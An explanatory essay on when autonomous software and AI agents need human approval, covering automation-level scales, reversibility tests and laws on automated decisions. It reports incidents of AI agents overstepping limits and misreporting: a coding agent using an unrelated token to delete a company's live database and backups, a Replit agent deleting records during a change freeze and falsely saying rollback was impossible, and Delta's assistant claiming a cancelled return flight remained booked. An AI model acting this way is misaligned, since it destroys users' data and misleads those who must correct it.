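# When autonomous software needs human sign-off for consequential decisions

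## What a sign-off threshold is

A sign-off threshold is a rule that separates the decisions software may carry out alone from those a person must approve first. An organisation needs such a rule once its software does more than advise staff and begins to pay refunds, refuse claims, rebook passengers or block accounts by itself. Engineers and psychologists developed most of the vocabulary for this idea between the 1970s and the 1990s, for undersea robots and airliners, and it applies to offices with little change.

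Suppose an airline receives 10,000 refund requests a day. One passenger writes that her flight left five hours late and asks for her $340 back. Software reads the request, looks up the flight and the fare rules, and works out whether she is owed the refund. A clerk can get involved at one of three points. The clerk can approve the refund before any money moves, watch the queue of pending payments and stop this one before it goes out, or hear about the decision afterwards, when the passenger complains about a refusal or an auditor finds a payment that the rules did not allow.

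Sign-off is a person's approval of the software's decision before it takes effect. Watching the queue and handling complaints are therefore not sign-off. Under the airline's threshold, the software might pay refunds of up to $200 without asking and send larger ones to a clerk. The referral rate is the share of decisions that the software sends to a person.

Thresholds matter most for consequential decisions, including refusals, that change someone's money, rights, health, safety or plans in a way they would notice and mind. If an airline requires sign-off only for payouts above a certain amount, it limits overpayment, but its software can still reject a passenger's valid $60 claim without human review.

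People also exercise control even earlier, when they decide whether to switch the software on. The University of York advises in its guidance on human control that when nobody has the time, knowledge or skill to override a system while it runs, the organisation must establish enough confidence in it beforehand, and human control means deciding whether to let it operate. Setting a threshold is partly a decision of this kind, because whoever writes "$200" into the rule settles thousands of small cases in advance without seeing them.

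### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale for dividing work between a person and a computer comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot to do the work unaided, so the operator and the computer had to share it. Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels of sharing. The table follows the later wording in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) and adds what each level would mean for the refund.

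| Level | What the computer does | The refund request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance; the human decides and does everything | The clerk looks up the flight, decides and pays |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Lists full refund, part refund, voucher and refusal |
| 3 | Narrows the selection down to a few | Shows the two outcomes that the fare rules permit |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Recommends a full refund, which the clerk pays herself |
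| 5 | Executes that suggestion if the human approves | Pays when the clerk presses "approve" |
| 6 | Allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution | Holds the payment for 30 minutes, then pays |
| 7 | Executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human | Pays at once and adds the case to the clerk's daily list |
| 8 | Informs the human only if asked | Pays, and keeps a record for anyone who looks |
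| 9 | Informs the human only if the computer decides to | Pays, and reports the cases that it rates as odd |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human | Pays or refuses, and reports nothing |

Most arguments about sign-off concern levels 5, 6 and 7. The sharpest difference is between 5 and 6, which treat a lack of response in opposite ways. If the clerk goes to lunch without responding, the passenger has to wait for the payment at level 5, while at level 6 the software sends it anyway. The two screens might look almost identical, with a proposed payment and a couple of buttons.

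How useful a veto period is depends on its length relative to the time between checks. Suppose payments arrive evenly through the day, each waits 30 minutes, and the clerk checks the queue once an hour. Half of the payments will leave before she sees them. For that half, the airline is operating at level 7, even if its procedures list a different level.

At level 7 the clerk can only undo a decision after the software has carried it out. That may be enough for a refund sent to the wrong card, but it doesn't help a passenger who missed a funeral because the software cancelled her seat. The software must still report every decision at level 7. At level 9 it chooses which decisions to report, and it often hasn't detected the errors that people most need to see.

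There is a fair amount of evidence that people are bad at the monitoring level 6 requires. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, reviewed psychological research and flight simulator studies and concluded that people are relatively poor monitors who often miss problems once they have delegated a task to a machine. Pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check the readings that would confirm what they expect, which makes them less likely to notice an action they did not expect. In some aircraft, for example, changing the landing runway in the flight computer also deletes the altitude restrictions the crew entered for the descent, and pilots often miss the deletion. Similarly, a clerk who scans the refund queue for large sums could miss fifty small payments to one account.

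The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* makes a similar criticism of supervision outside the cockpit. A person "on the loop" oversees a running system rather than approving each step. The paper argues that these supervisors get bored and stop paying attention, and that many systems run too fast for anyone to challenge them. A veto still has some value, but these problems suggest that an organisation should not treat level 6 as a slightly quicker version of level 5.

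### Four things to automate

The 2000 paper's main addition was to split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each to a different degree, which a single number for the whole system doesn't show. The airline's software might fetch the flight record and calculate the entitlement with no human involvement, recommend a refund for the clerk to approve, and then make the payment automatically.

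This matters for sign-off because the person who approves a decision has usually trusted the software's information gathering and analysis without checking them. If the software retrieved the wrong flight record, the clerk sees a recommendation that would be sensible if the record were right, and her screen may show no sign of the error. An organisation can therefore truthfully report that a person approves every refund even if nobody checks the facts behind any of them.

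It also seems to matter which function the software takes over. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber gave people a dynamic control task and varied how much of it the computer did. People performed significantly worse when they and the computer generated the options jointly than when either generated them alone. When the computer selected among the options, people had less work and a better grasp of the situation, but performance improved only slightly. So more human involvement did not help at every stage, at least in that laboratory task.

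Researchers disagree about how far such results generalize. Parasuraman and his colleagues offered their model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent. Kaber has since proposed that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed in a reply, describing a frustrating gap between the models' predictions and what people observe in practice. The scale is useful for stating exactly what software is allowed to do, but it is much less reliable for predicting how well people will work with it. Regulators such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which has its own AI levels, also ask for other evidence.

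### Consent and exception

Aviation describes the same choice with fewer terms. In *Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (1996), Charles Billings, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, distinguished management by consent from management by exception. Under management by consent, the software acts only after a person agrees, which is level 5. Under management by exception, it acts unless a person stops it, which is level 6, or closer to level 7 when stopping it means reversing something that has already begun.

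Olson and Sarter (2000), in *Automation management strategies*, asked 206 airline pilots whether they preferred management by consent, management by exception or full automation. The pilots strongly favoured consent, most often because it gave them control. Their preference shifted towards exception under high time pressure, high workload and low task criticality.

Low criticality is a good reason to ask for less approval, since an error would do little harm. Time pressure and workload make approval more of a nuisance for the person giving it, but they don't make the software's mistakes any less harmful. An organisation that drops sign-off whenever its staff are overrun will tend to drop it on its worst days, when unusual cases are common and the software may be furthest from the conditions its designers expected.

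Keeping the approval step on such days does not solve the problem by itself. Olson writes that people under time pressure use less of the available information, treat it more superficially and lock on to one strategy. He describes a 1999 simulator study of a system that loaded air traffic control's text instructions directly into the aircraft's flight computers. Time pressure significantly reduced the pilots' ability to detect problems. Pilots who used the automatic loading were also less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above their current one. When the aircraft then climbed, some of them began troubleshooting the autopilot, which they presumed was faulty.

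The survey recorded pilots' stated preferences, so it cannot show which arrangement is safer. Of the pilots, 78.2% reported that automation had surprised them at some point, and substantial numbers said that overriding it was too easy, too difficult, or both. Olson cites a study in which more than three quarters of the reported override problems concerned reprogramming the system rather than taking manual control. Similar problems are probably common in offices. A clerk can cancel a wrong refund with one click, but if she must then calculate the right one by hand, and has forty more waiting, she will use the button less often than its designers assumed.

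### The same choice in AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that plans its own steps and carries them out through other software. Because the agent may take a route that nobody wrote down beforehand, it is harder to say in advance where a person should step in. The methods for involving a person are still familiar. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes building applications out of agents, tools, data sources and human checkpoints. At a checkpoint, execution pauses for a person's permission, clarification or other input. A separate specification sets limits on permitted behaviour, and software outside the agent enforces them, so control does not rely on the agent keeping to them. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists approval gates among its six dimensions for comparing the software that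 surrounds a model.

Commercial products already cover the middle of the 1978 scale. The to-do application Todoist works at level 5 for what it calls high-impact steps. Todoist's *Add Human in the Loop to your automation* describes an automation that is about to delete twelve completed tasks and asks the user before continuing. The software adds this step automatically for bulk or irreversible changes, so the vendor has in effect set a threshold for the customer.

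Gmail's "Undo Send" is a small case of level 6. AI Design Patterns' *Time-Delayed Execution* recommends the same cancellable countdown, from five seconds to several minutes, for agents that send emails or charge payments. The analogy is imperfect because someone who has just pressed "send" is looking at the screen and knows what she wrote. Five seconds gives very little protection against an email that an agent wrote while its user was in a meeting.

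Level 7 corresponds to what the automation vendor Magical calls supervised autonomy, in which the agent acts immediately and a reviewer sees its logged decisions within a set period. Magical's *Human intervention and review* recommends this where speed matters, mistakes are recoverable and a wrong decision has moderate consequences, as in reordering supplies. Its test is whether catching the mistake within 24 hours would be fast enough. But the same page tells customers to implement this by inserting a "Checkpoint" command immediately before the agent completes the action. If that command holds the agent until someone responds, the customer has a level 5 system that is described as level 7. What a system does when nobody answers is therefore better evidence of its level than the product's labels.

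An agent takes all other actions without asking or notifying anyone. A working system will normally require approval for some actions, notice for others and neither for the rest.

### Too many approvals, or too few

If the airline has two clerks who each review refunds for eight hours a day, and all 10,000 requests need sign-off, the clerks have under six seconds per case. Either a backlog builds up and passengers wait for money the airline owes them, or the clerks press "approve" fast enough to keep up.

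A six-second review is realistic. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that people often rubber-stamp automated decisions after looking for three to five seconds, and that organisations use this to claim that a human decided. The witness called this "quasi-automation". People may approve carelessly because they are hurried or because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. The airline then pays two clerks and gets little checking in return. It may even be worse off than with no approval step if managers relax other controls because they believe somebody is reading each case.

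Now suppose that only refunds above $200 need sign-off and that they make up 8% of requests. The clerks have 800 cases a day and 72 seconds for each, which is enough to open the flight record. The software decides the other 9,200 without review. If it gets one in a hundred of them wrong, 92 passengers a day receive the wrong answer, and many of those wrongly refused a refund will never complain.

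Lowering the threshold to $100 would send some of those 92 errors to a clerk. Unless the airline also hired more clerks, the current ones would have less time for every case they already review, including the largest.

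## Sorting decisions by harm, reversibility and time

A dollar limit works fairly well for refunds because they differ mainly in size. But most software that acts for a company does several different kinds of tasks, and no single number ranks them. Delta Air Lines' Concierge, an AI assistant in the airline's app, tracks bags, looks up account details and helps passengers rebook during disruptions. Future Travel Experience's *Delta rolls out AI-powered Concierge to all SkyMiles Members* (2026) adds that it can now also cancel a trip and request the refund in the same conversation. If Delta gave Concierge a single grade, it would have to either make passengers wait for a clerk to locate their bags or let the software cancel trips unchecked.

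Canada's federal government grades whole systems. Departments must complete the questionnaire in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. The total places a project in one of four levels, and human involvement increases with the level. Questions about data can add up to 55 points, and questions about impact, including how long the effects last and whether they can be reversed, can add up to 52. This scoring may be a sensible way to decide how much scrutiny a project needs, but it doesn't identify which of the project's actions should wait for a person. The Secretariat also tells departments to pick the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, but the opposite rule is safer for sorting actions.

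It is better to start with a list of everything the software has permission to do, which is often more than its owner bought it to do. A useful entry names the action, its largest scope and how the software carries it out, as in "cancels a whole itinerary through the ticketing system" rather than the vague "handles cancellations".

### Six questions

Each action on the list then gets a grade on six questions:

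1. How bad is the worst credible result?
2. How many people does one error reach?
3. Can anyone undo the action, and who?
4. How long is there to decide?
5. Would anyone notice the error?
6. Who bears its cost?

A decision's harm grade should reflect its worst credible outcome, which excludes far-fetched disasters but may be worse than the typical result. A cancelled seat usually delays a passenger by a few hours. But an airline cancels thousands of seats a year, and some will belong to people travelling to an operation or a funeral, so the grade should account for the harm to them. Aviation authorities also use severity classes, from minor to catastrophic, to grade harm.

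The second question is whether an error would happen once or be repeated many times. The travel blog View from the Wing (2026) points out that a bad reservations agent damages one booking at a time, while a defective AI workflow can damage thousands in the same way. It reports that Delta's marketing chief said Concierge reached 5% of app users in June 2026. By August, Delta had opened it to every member of its loyalty scheme. Cancelling a trip therefore deserved a worse grade on this question in August than in June, even though the action was the same.

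Time to decide is how long a decision can wait before the delay itself does harm. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) works through designs for four settings with different time limits: 60 seconds to assess an emergency patient, five minutes for a fault alert on a telephone network, four hours for a small-business loan, and eight hours for a review of 500 contracts. These limits are design assumptions, not measurements. The contract review allows an average of about 58 seconds per contract, slightly less than the limit for assessing a patient.

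The last two questions are easy to skip because answering them requires information from outside the software. A company soon hears about a refund it sent to the wrong card, but it may never hear from someone who was wrongly refused and assumed the refusal was correct. And if the customer pays for a mistake, the company's accounts will leave out that cost and make the software look cheaper than it is.

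Several of the answers combine into a rough test of whether an action is reversible in practice:

time to notice + time to undo < time until the harm

Suppose software moves a passenger off her flight by mistake, she notices after two hours, and a clerk needs one hour to put her back. The action is reversible if the flight leaves five hours after the mistake but not if it leaves after two and a half, even though the clerk's screen shows the same "restore" button in both cases.

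### Why people misjudge reversibility

On 3 August 2026 a Delta frequent flyer complained on X that Concierge had cancelled her flight home. View from the Wing published her account with the refund receipt she had posted. She had used miles to book a round trip between New York and Los Angeles, and wanted to cancel the outbound flight but keep the return. Concierge told her that it had cancelled the outbound flight and that the return "remains booked". The receipt lists both flights and shows that Delta refunded all 32,400 miles and the $11.20 in taxes. She said customer service then told her that it couldn't help and that a one-way ticket home would cost almost twice as much.

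This is one passenger's report, so it can't show how common the fault is or what caused it. The blog's guess is that Concierge cancelled the entire ticket because a round trip can be one ticket covering two flights. It also guesses that the chat message was based on her request and wasn't checked against what the ticketing system had done. When Delta announced the wider rollout, it noted that Concierge "only supports full-itinerary cancellations", a limit that Airways Magazine also reported. This limit is consistent with the guess but doesn't prove it. If the guess is right, the passenger asked for something the software couldn't do, and it did the closest thing it could.

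An airline cancellation can be hard to undo even when the customer gets a full refund. The Delta customer got every mile back but lost a seat at a price that Delta no longer offered, and only Delta could restore that, by covering the difference. The same blog describes a human agent at Virgin Atlantic who cancelled a reader's business-class booking on another airline without permission. The seat did not become available again. Virgin first said that it couldn't fix the problem, but later let the passenger buy a replacement at Virgin's expense. Whether a customer can get a mistake undone therefore depends a good deal on whether she reaches someone with the authority to spend money on it.

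People also make the opposite mistake of treating a recoverable loss as permanent. PocketOS is a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, describes how a coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) encountered a credentials problem on 24 April 2026 while working on a test copy of the system. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Within nine seconds PocketOS had lost its live database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and nobody there knew it also permitted deletions. A list of the agent's possible actions based on its purpose would not have included deleting the volume.

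The next morning, staff at rental counters had no record of the customers who came to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories and emails. Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, and Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, Abdelwahab explains that the company also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster.

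Whether the deletion could be reversed depended on how it was made. A customer who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The same deletion through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect at once. Less than two weeks earlier, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, had asked on Railway's help forum about a volume deleted that way, and an employee had replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both methods. But when docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asked for a similar rescue, someone replied on the forum that Railway could not provide one. A command inside the database had erased that customer's data but left the volume intact, so the safeguards for deleted volumes did not apply.

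PocketOS also fails the timing test. Crane noticed the problem within minutes, but the harm occurred on Saturday morning and the recovery took until Monday. Like the Delta passenger, the company eventually got back what the computer had recorded, but too late to help its customers on Saturday.

An agent's own opinion is poor evidence of whether an action can be reversed. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy, though a model's account of its own reasons may be wrong. In July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit made the opposite mistake. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that the agent deleted live records on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on changes, then told the user, Jason Lemkin, that he could not roll the deletion back. He tried anyway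 and recovered the data. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the records were real but the application was a demonstration, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

People can also trust a backup too much when one error can affect both the original and the copy. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes a deletion by Google Cloud from which Google's copies in other regions did not protect a $124 billion fund. The fund kept its data because it had a backup with another company.

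Before listing an action as "reversible", someone should carry it out on a trial case, by the same route the software will use, and then reverse it. They should record how long the reversal took and what it did not restore.

### Granting and refusing

An airline's refund software can make two kinds of mistake that deserve different treatment. If it wrongly pays a $60 refund, the airline loses $60 and an auditor can find the payment. If it wrongly refuses one, the passenger loses $60, and the mistake is harder to find because the record looks the same as one for a correct refusal.

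The airline will find more of its overpayments than its wrongful refusals, because an audit of payments doesn't cover refusals. If half of the 92 wrong decisions a day in its unreviewed refunds are overpayments and half are wrongful refusals, a full audit of payments would find all 46 overpayments. If one in ten wrongly refused passengers complains, the airline would learn of only about five of the 46 wrongful refusals. A manager who adjusts the software to reduce its known errors will then make it stricter, and wrongful refusals will probably rise while the reported error rate falls.

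It therefore makes sense to let software grant small claims on its own and to send refusals of the same size to a person. Some American health-insurance laws make a similar distinction. A refusal may be easier to reverse than a payment, since a passenger can appeal but money sent to a fraudster is gone. However, an appeal only helps a passenger who knows she has grounds for one. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments with higher-impact systems to give people a meaningful explanation with any decision that denies a benefit or service. A company that cannot review every refusal can at least explain each one, which would make wrong refusals easier to notice.

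Granting a request sometimes needs more care than refusing it. For large payments to new bank accounts, fraud is probably the stronger concern, so granting should need human approval. In emergency medicine, underrating a patient's urgency is worse than overrating it. Huang and Zhou therefore bias the checking step in their triage design towards higher urgency, although their system only advises the nurse. If a hospital allowed such software to act, the same reasoning would let it raise a patient's priority on its own but require a nurse's approval to lower it.

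### Customer-facing and safety-critical decisions

The six questions show why advice from airline customer service does not transfer well to cockpits, or vice versa. The table compares typical cases based on reasoning from the examples, since nobody seems to have collected error rates for both settings on a common scale.

| Question | Customer-facing: refunds, rebookings, claims | Safety-critical: flight control, emergency triage |
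|---|---|---|
| Worst credible result | Lost money or a missed trip | Death or serious injury |
| People one error reaches | One customer, or everyone with a similar case if the rule is wrong | One patient or a full aircraft, and every site with the same software if the design is wrong |
| Who can undo it | Usually staff, if they have the authority and the budget | Nobody, once the injury has happened |
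| Time to decide | Minutes to days | Often seconds |
| Would anyone notice | The customer may; the company often depends on her to complain | Everyone notices an accident, but near misses can pass unseen |
| Who bears the cost | The customer first, and the company if it compensates her | The people injured, then the operator through claims and investigations |

At 92 customer errors a day, the airline would make 2,760 in a month, enough to measure any improvement within weeks by checking a random sample of decisions. A refund and an apology can repair most of these errors. But a company that doesn't pay for an error has little reason to look for it, so rules, complaint routes and audits help most with errors of this kind.

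Serious safety errors are rare, so a year without an accident gives an operator only weak evidence that its software is safe. When an accident does happen, correcting the error afterward does not undo the harm.

Sorting decisions by harm and reversibility works least well when time is short. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, sorts AI agents' actions by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run without human involvement. Medium-risk actions run while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. If no reviewer answers, AWS recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. This is good advice for a cloud server, where the safe default is normally to do nothing, but an aircraft descending towards a mountain has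 no safe default. The rule would require approval for a high-risk, irreversible action to save the aircraft, and waiting for it might kill everyone on board.

The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) recommends oversight in proportion to risk, with more formal and fail-safe processes where the risk to people is high. This principle still applies in the mountain example if the oversight can come earlier, when someone decides whether to switch the system on.

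In the telephone-network design, the agent repairs low-priority faults alone but must pass faults in the two most serious grades to an engineer. This keeps the agent away from the most damaging repairs, but gives the engineer the hardest problems with the same five-minute limit.

### Cases that cross the line

The split between the two settings is a first guess that a single fact about a person can overturn. Suppose a storm cancels an evening flight and the airline's software moves a passenger to one the next morning. Most people would only be inconvenienced, but this passenger has diabetes, her insulin is in a checked bag, and the airport's pharmacy has closed. The rebooking now puts her health at risk, and the software has no information about how soon she needs the insulin.

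When airline software rebooks passengers overnight, it could ask each one whether they need medication or other care before morning, and send those who say yes to a person at once. This would be more useful than requiring approval for every rebooking. In a storm, that requirement would put thousands of people in a queue, including those who need care, and a clerk who saw only the flight numbers would approve their changes anyway. The question takes the other passengers a few seconds to answer. It will still miss people who don't read the message, so the airline also needs staff at the gate.

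Decisions that are acceptable individually can cause harm together. Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent* reports an example that Amazon's cloud chief, Matt Garman, used to introduce a product for enforcing rules on agents, which Delta is working with. Two parents, a small child and an infant need new seats after a disruption. Four separate rebookings could each satisfy the fare rules and still leave the infant on a different flight from both parents. No single ticket contains the error, so the family's rebooking should be graded as a whole.

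Software used in a high-stakes setting can also make low-stakes decisions. A hospital's software for reordering gloves is less safety-critical than its triage software, and treating both alike would use up nurses' attention on stock levels. If gloves run out during an epidemic, reordering them will need a higher risk grade.

### Sorting eight actions

AWS's three tiers supply most of the bins an organisation needs. On the ten-level scale, "act alone" is level 8 if the software keeps a record, "act and notify" is level 7 and "approve first" is level 5. The fourth bin, "never automate", holds actions the software should have no permission to take, so a person has to carry them out. AWS has no equivalent, but Huang and Zhou include one in their "approval gate", which first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then passes any on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a human. Because of this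 order, an action that nobody thought to list goes to a person.

| Action | Bin | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a passenger where her bag is | Act alone | It changes nothing, and she can ask again |
| Pay a refund of up to $200 that the fare rules allow | Act alone | The airline bears a small loss that it can count |
| Move a passenger to a later flight the same day, keeping other seats open for her | Act and notify | She can spot a mistake, and there is time to fix it |
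| Raise an emergency patient's priority | Act and notify | Delay is more dangerous than a needless upgrade |
| Refuse a refund | Approve first | The passenger pays for an error that few people would notice |
| Cancel one flight of a round trip | Approve first | The old price may be gone for good |
| Rebook overnight a passenger who has reported a medical need | Approve first | The worst credible result is serious illness |
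| Delete live booking data and its backups | Never automate | One error reaches every customer, and recovery may come too late |

Several of these placements depend on conditions. The same-day rebooking belongs in "act and notify" only if the notice goes to the passenger. AWS's version of the tier notifies an operator, who can't know that the passenger has to be at a wedding by six. The passenger is the best person to approve the partial cancellation, provided the screen first shows the exact transaction and the new price. View from the Wing argues that Delta's system should have done this. A clerk adds little there unless the software can't do what the passenger wants.

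Raising a patient's priority is the most debatable entry. Each upgrade moves someone else down the queue, and the ranking would become useless if the software upgraded half the patients. A hospital might limit how many upgrades the software can make each hour without human sign-off.

Clerks may not have enough time to review every refusal. If the airline refuses 2,000 of its 10,000 daily requests, its two clerks would have about 29 seconds for each refusal, even if they reviewed nothing else. The airline could hire more clerks, or it could let the software refuse the clearest cases, such as a delay claim for a flight that landed on time, and give customers an explanation and a simple way to appeal. The second option is cheaper, but its safety depends on accurate flight records.

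A company can also move an action to a different category by changing how the action works. Once Railway delayed every volume deletion by 48 hours, deleting an unused test volume became a reasonable candidate for "act and notify", as long as someone will read the notice within two days. It would still be a bad idea to leave a deletion to the agent late on a Friday before a holiday weekend.

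## Where the law requires a person to decide

Putting refund refusals under "approve first" was a judgement that a sensible company could disagree with. For some other decisions, the law requires a person's involvement. The company should identify these before it calculates anything, because an illegal threshold is unacceptable however much of the clerks' time it saves.

Some of these laws require a person to sign off on the software's decision or to make the decision themselves. Others let software decide but entitle the person affected to a human review afterwards. The EU's AI Act requires that someone be able to oversee the system and stop it, but mostly doesn't require a person to approve individual decisions.

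### Decisions that need a person beforehand

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Software may still decide alone where this is necessary for a contract with the person, where a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or where the person has explicitly consented. Refusing a loan is clearly significant, and cancelling someone's flight to a surgical operation might be, but refusing a $60 refund probably isn't.

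In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it much harder for companies to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk issue a refusal based on a software score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored how likely a woman was to repay, and a lender had refused her a loan. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender is usually seen as making the decision. A clerk's approval at the lender therefore doesn't avoid the rules if the score has effectively settled the matter before the clerk sees the file.

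The EU's Platform Work Directive is stricter but covers only people who get work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, including the self-employed. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, even if the worker consents to automation. A platform that wants to suspend a driver at three in the morning therefore needs someone on duty to make the decision. That is expensive, but reviewing the suspension afterwards would not protect the driver's income, because she earns nothing while she waits.

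California's closest equivalent bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a human must corroborate the decision. The employer can't use an output that this person fails to corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee must also receive written notice that the system was the primary basis for the decision and that a human reviewed the result. If someone shows that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it complied or that it did not rely primarily on the output. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

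Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill a year earlier, complaining that it burdened businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). The bill also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). A driver whose app deactivates her account is therefore better protected in the EU than in California, unless she counts as an employee.

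Several American states treat approvals and refusals differently in health insurance. Insurers require doctors to get approval in advance for many treatments, and software now handles much of this work. California's SB 1120 bars such software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, and reserves that judgement for a licensed clinician. Texas bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system, even in part, to make an adverse determination. In Arizona a medical director must review each denial individually and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. None of the three laws stops software from approving treatment. State insurance law generally doesn't reach the self-funded health plans that many large American employers run, so these laws leave a large gap.

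California has since extended the idea from insurers to providers. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

### Review on request

When a company in the EU relies on the contract or consent exception, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. She can hardly contest a decision without knowing how the software reached it. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated check rated her credit as too poor. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. An explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be enough,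 but a complex formula would not. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Software may now make most significant decisions without prior human involvement, provided that the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions survive mainly for sensitive data, such as health records.

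Colorado has made a similar change to its general AI law. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that the state's 2024 statute would have required annual impact assessments and a risk management programme, but the legislature replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, focuses on individual decisions. A company must give notice that it uses the software, explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, and offer meaningful human review on request "to the extent commercially reasonable".

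The bill uses "consequential decision" in a narrower sense than the one given at the start. The term covers education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, but excludes customer service triage and fraud prevention. It therefore applies to software that ranks an airline's job applicants but not to the airline's refund software. The bill also affects much less of insurance and health care than the list suggests. It treats insurers that fall under Colorado's separate rules on insurance algorithms as already compliant, and it exempts most hospitals, doctors and health plans that federal health privacy law covers.

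The requirement then depends on what "commercially reasonable" means. The rules Colorado adopted in November list the potential harm to the consumer, the cost of review, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff as factors, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A company that declines to review a case must support its refusal with specific evidence. This should discourage blanket refusals, though a company with few trained reviewers could still cite that shortage.

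Review on request also has to finish while the decision can still be reversed. Jones Walker notes that an October draft of the rules would have given companies 45 days to complete a review. An applicant could wait 30 days for the explanation and another 45 for the review, plus however long she took to ask for it, and by then somebody else would probably have the job.

### Oversight of the system

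Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and emergency triage. Their makers must design them so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

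Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. Two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for police and border agencies. A bank could comply fully with Article 14 and still refuse loans automatically, if one of the GDPR's exceptions allowed it. Complying with either law therefore doesn't guarantee compliance with the other.

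### The position in December 2026

| Law | Role of the person | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decides, with exceptions | In force since 2018 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Decides on suspensions and dismissals | Member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt it, so a worker's position depends on national law |
| California SB 947 | Corroborates firing and discipline | Signed on 30 September 2026; applies from 1 July 2027 |
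| State laws on denials of care | A clinician decides | In force in California, Texas and Arizona |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Reviews on request | Rules on automated decisions in force since February 2026 |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Decides, or hears appeals | Apply from 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Reviews on request, if commercially reasonable | Applies from 1 January 2027; a court order restricts enforcement |
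| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Oversees the system | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

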